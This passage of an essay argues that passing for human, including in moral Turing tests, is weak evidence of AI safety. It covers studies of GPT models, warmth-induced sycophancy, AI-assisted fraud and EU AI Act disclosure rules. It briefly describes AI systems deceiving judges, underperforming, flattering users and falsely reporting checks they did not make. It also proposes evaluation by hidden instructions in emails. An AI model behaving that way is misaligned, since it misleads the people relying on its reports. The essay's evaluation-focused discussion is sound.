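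Comparing the system with people is harder still. If the system gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 answers and pharmacists do so once in 10,000, the system gives harmful answers ten times as often. But a test with 100 answers from each would have about a 90% chance of containing no harmful answers. Reliably detecting the difference would take more than 10,000 answers from each.

### Beyond the questions in the test

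When a pharmacist has answered 100 questions sensibly, her employer can also predict a good deal about how she will behave on a bad day. She has trained for years, could lose her licence, and will probably ask a colleague if a prescription confuses her. He is relying on what he knows about people in general. An AI system may produce similar answers in a very different way, so he can't assume that the rest of its behaviour will be similar.

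MINT Lab's review *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two standard questionnaires, one about abstract moral values and one about concrete cases. Within each questionnaire, both models answered about as consistently as people do. But people's abstract values account for 17% to 38% of the variation in their concrete judgements, while the models' accounted for only 1% to 10%. Someone who had read only the answers about values would have seen no sign of this. Those models are old and newer ones may do better, but whether one kind of answer predicts the other still needs checking.

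Passing for human is weaker evidence of safety when a system has access to tools. If the system only recommends deleting duplicate patient records, a person can read the recommendation and disagree before any harm is done. If it can delete the records itself, the same judgement may destroy the only copy of someone's allergy history. A careful clerk would check for a backup first. A developer who has only compared the clerk's letters with the system's has no evidence about whether the system would check too, because writing those letters didn't require it.

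The number of copies matters as well. Suppose a hospital group employs 1,000 clerks, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misreading a new form. If their mistakes are independent, about one clerk will misread it, and a colleague may notice. Now suppose the group replaces them with 1,000 copies of one system that has the same chance of misreading the form. The average number of mistakes is the same, but usually no copy misreads the form, and occasionally all 1,000 do, with no colleague left who reads it differently. A blind test that compares one clerk's answer with one of the system's can't detect this difference.

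### The moral Turing test

An evaluator worried about bad behaviour could try testing morality directly. In 2000 the philosophers Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which limits Turing's game to questions about right and wrong. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) describes a second version, in which the interrogator reads descriptions of morally significant actions by a machine and a person, then tries to identify the machine.

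Allen and his co-authors noticed that a machine could fail the test by giving better answers than people do, which is the ceiling argument. They therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which of two respondents, one human and one machine, is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

Thomas and Hussain object that talking about morality isn't the same as acting morally. A man can sincerely say that helping people in need is good and never help anyone. They also object to the second version, because a description of an action is not the action. This second objection goes too far. An accurate report of what a machine did is good evidence about its conduct, and courts rely on such reports every day. The second version's weakness is that somebody has to choose which actions to describe.

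Their paper builds on a 2016 argument by Arnold and Scheutz that imitation is the wrong basis for a moral test. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by giving the expected answer for a bad reason. It could also pass while behaving worse than it is able to. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to build systems whose reasoning others can inspect, so that people can predict what a system will do and hold someone accountable for it.

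The comparative version gives a machine credit for being better than people, but it doesn't address deception or bad reasons. Inspecting the reasoning may not solve this, because a language model's written reasons may be a poor guide to how it reached its answer, as with Haverals and Martin's AI judges.

Bohn (2024) defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, arguing that passing it is good enough evidence that an AI can act morally, even if failing proves little. But evidence that a system can act morally doesn't show how often it will. A pharmacist who acts morally on most days may still occasionally steal drugs.

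### What happened when people took the test

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both kinds of comparison. They collected short explanations of why ten actions were or weren't wrong. Five of the actions were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human explanations were the best of those written by 68 philosophy undergraduates. GPT-4 wrote the others, and the researchers kept its first answer each time.

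The analysis covered 286 American adults, who first compared the explanations without being told that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy and fair, among other things, and agreed with them more. Ratings for compassion did not differ significantly. The gap was largest for intelligence, where GPT-4's explanations came out ahead in about three more of the ten pairs than the students' did, on average.

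Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked them which one. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, and did significantly better than chance on nine of the ten pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Participants mentioned word choice and length as clues, but Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the quality of GPT-4's answers also gave it away.

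We can learn little from either result about whether GPT-4 is safe. Almost everyone already knows that armed robbery is wrong, and a system can explain why while helping somebody plan a robbery. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral rules from conventions. They expect models to behave differently from people in other circumstances because models work so differently inside. They worry most that people impressed by a model's moral advice may follow it uncritically.

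*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used harder cases. Its 60 scenarios included personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, impersonal ones, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar, and choices with no moral stakes. Thirty people and two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family answered each scenario with a verdict and a reason. New participants then read about 46 answers each, guessed who had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

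People found the better model easier to spot, identifying the author correctly 71% of the time with the newer model and 64% with the older one. In personal dilemmas, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones. Yet across both models, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had actually written them. This difference wasn't significant for the newer model's set of personal dilemmas.

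Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But participants weren't told who wrote each answer, so, as with the favourite pictures in the AI Art Turing Test, the effect could run the other way. Participants may have thought a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it. They did treat words like "save" and "lives", which suggest weighing harms against benefits, as a sign of AI, but the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save several, and the newer model was less willing in personal dilemmas.

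Garcia and colleagues also had a GPT-3.5 model shorten the older model's answers and add occasional spelling mistakes while keeping the meaning the same. Detection fell but stayed above chance. The edits were meant to leave the quality of the advice unchanged, so the drop in detection came from the style. A developer could use the same method to bring a model closer to passing for human without making its moral judgement any safer.

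The models' verdicts also illustrate how nearly all copies of a model can make the same mistake. People were more willing to sacrifice someone in impersonal dilemmas than in personal ones, by 0.69 standard deviations. The newer model showed the same tendency, but by 12 standard deviations, which suggests that its 30 runs gave almost identical verdicts where 30 people would have disagreed. Garcia and colleagues think that training models to give socially accepted answers may make their verdicts less varied.

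These models are several generations old, and Garcia and colleagues say that their results need retesting on newer ones. But the test would leave out the same things with better models. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing tests of moral competence and found significant shortcomings. Most such tests present a ready-made dilemma with the relevant facts already picked out. A nurse on a busy ward has to recognize for herself that she is facing a dilemma and notice the relevant facts among many others.

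According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its researcher May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere reach a similar conclusion in a *Nature* paper. They argue that current methods can't prove that a model is morally competent, and that such proof matters before anyone relies on a model for tasks like allocating organ transplants. They think the evidence should show how and why a model responds to a situation as it does, not just that its advice is plausible.

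### Sounding human and passing for human

A system can sound human without anyone mistaking it for a person. A bank's chatbot labelled "virtual assistant" may say that it is happy to help and sorry about the lost card. The persona that let GPT-4.5 pass as a person was shy and used slang, which wouldn't suit a bank's customer service. Evidence about human-like manner therefore isn't direct evidence about passing. But the effects of manner on reliability still matter, because developers who want people to trust their systems often work on manner.

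In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to be warmer were less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Their instructions for making an answer warmer called for empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, in the tone of a trusted friend.

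The same instructions required the warmer version to keep every factual detail, be hardly any longer than the original, and leave code, equations and quotations exactly as they were. If the rewriting worked as intended, training on wrong answers was not what made the models less reliable.

One possible reason is that, in the human writing models learn from, people who comfort others often agree with them too. A friend who wants to cheer someone up may let a mistaken belief pass, and a model trained to sound like that friend could learn to do the same. This would be dangerous for a frightened patient who is wrong about her medicine, because she is most likely to welcome a warm answer that confirms her mistake.

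The finding shows that making a system's manner more human, in this case warmer, can make its answers less safe. It covers only warmth, and a brusque pharmacist is just as human as a kind one. It also doesn't show that a warm system has to be unreliable, since a developer might find a training method that avoids the problem.

Users may not even want models to sound human. *HumT DumT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how human-like a text's tone is and applied it to more than 400,000 examples from records of people's preferences and their use of language models. People liked human-like text less. In a separate user study, people felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers wordier and less informative, and that a phrase like "I can imagine that feeling" could mislead because a model can't do what it describes.

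Cheng and colleagues then trained a model to sound less human, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its performance didn't suffer. So developers can make this change without an obvious drawback. But the result is an average, and someone who is grieving may want different phrasing from someone fixing a spreadsheet. People may also dislike "I can imagine that feeling" because they know it comes from a chatbot, so the study can't show how they would react to the same words in a blind test.

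### When passing is the harm

A fraudster uses an AI system to write a message to a woman, posing as her son. It says that he has a new number and needs help with the rent by tonight. The message is polite and well written, and it sounds just like him.

Here, a system that scores higher on a blind test is more dangerous. An evaluator who checked the message for insults, false medical claims or bomb-making instructions would miss the harm, which comes entirely from the mother's belief about who sent it.

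Scale again matters more than a high success rate. If the system sends a million such messages and one recipient in 1,000 pays, the fraudster has 1,000 victims. A person who spent ten minutes typing each message, eight hours a day, would need about 57 years to send as many.

Impersonation can mislead officials about public opinion, which is harmful even if nobody loses money. A councillor who receives 1,000 letters against a new road takes notice because 1,000 people cared enough to write. If one person had a machine write them all under invented names, the councillor would be wrong about what local people think, even if each letter was accurate and well argued.

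Disclosure rules target this kind of harm. The most important is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *AI Act update*, a summary by Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, organisations must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless that is obvious. AI-generated text, images, video and audio must also carry a mark that software can read. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the article covers deepfakes, emotion recognition and systems that sort people by biometric data.

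Generative systems already on the market before 2 August had an extension until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on marking their output, according to ComplianceHub, a website about regulation. That extension has now ended. According to the law firm COBALT, the European Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to a demand for safety evidence, since they include duties to manage risks and test systems. They were due to apply on the same day in August, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and surgical robots, Ropes & Gray gives the new date as August 2028. As of December 2026, a company in the EU must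 generally tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but the high-risk duties don't yet apply.

Passing for human is an odd target for a commercial chatbot, because a company that let its chatbot pass for a person with European customers would normally be breaking Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The company may still want to know how often customers would be fooled if they weren't told they were talking to an AI, since that shows how much they depend on being told.

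The duty does less to prevent deliberate fraud, because someone who is already stealing from the woman won't add a line saying that an AI wrote the message. A mark that software can read may help a phone company or social network filter such messages, but the fraudster can look for a system that doesn't add one, or retype a short text to remove any mark hidden in the file. The woman is safer if she rings her son on his old number, which works however human the message sounds.

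Disclosure also doesn't make a system's advice any better. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, it is still dangerous when labeled as machine-written. The label may lead people to check more carefully, which would help. But if it mainly makes them agree less with all of the system's answers, as the results of Garcia and colleagues suggest it might, they will reject some good answers along with the bad.

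### Looking for the failures themselves

An evaluator looking for rare harm can test where it is likely to occur. Suppose 1% of the questions to the pharmacy system concern doses for small children, and the system gets one in ten of those dangerously wrong and everything else right. One answer in 1,000 is then harmful. She would need about 3,000 randomly chosen questions to have a 95% chance of finding a harmful answer, but only 29 if they were all about children's doses.

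An evaluator can test for errors in children's doses only if she thinks to ask about them. A targeted test can show that a system fails in a particular way, but a system that passes may still fail on kinds of question that nobody tried. She also can't use the test to estimate the overall rate of harm unless she knows how common each kind of question is in real use. She therefore also needs a large random sample from real use, and checkers who know enough to recognise a wrong dose.

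User reports can reveal failures that no tester imagined, but they are a poor way to count failures. If a million answers include 1,000 harmful ones and users report one harmful answer in 50, the company receives 20 reports. Treating those as the full total would make the system look 50 times safer than it is. People are especially unlikely to report harm they don't notice, such as a dose that is slightly too low for months. Every report also arrives after the answer has gone out, so reports are most useful as a source of new targeted tests.

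For a system that can act, the evaluator should also check what it did. She could connect it to a copy of the pharmacy's software, filled with invented patients, and give it a week's worth of orders. If the system writes that it has checked every patient's allergies, she can look in the software's log to see whether it opened the records. She can also add an order that conflicts with an allergy, or hide an instruction in a supplier's email, and see whether the system stops, asks or carries on.

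Pharmacists should get the same orders and the same questions about children's doses. They make mistakes too, and a hospital choosing between them and the system needs to know whose mistakes are more frequent and more serious. That comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone could tell from the wording which answers came from the system.
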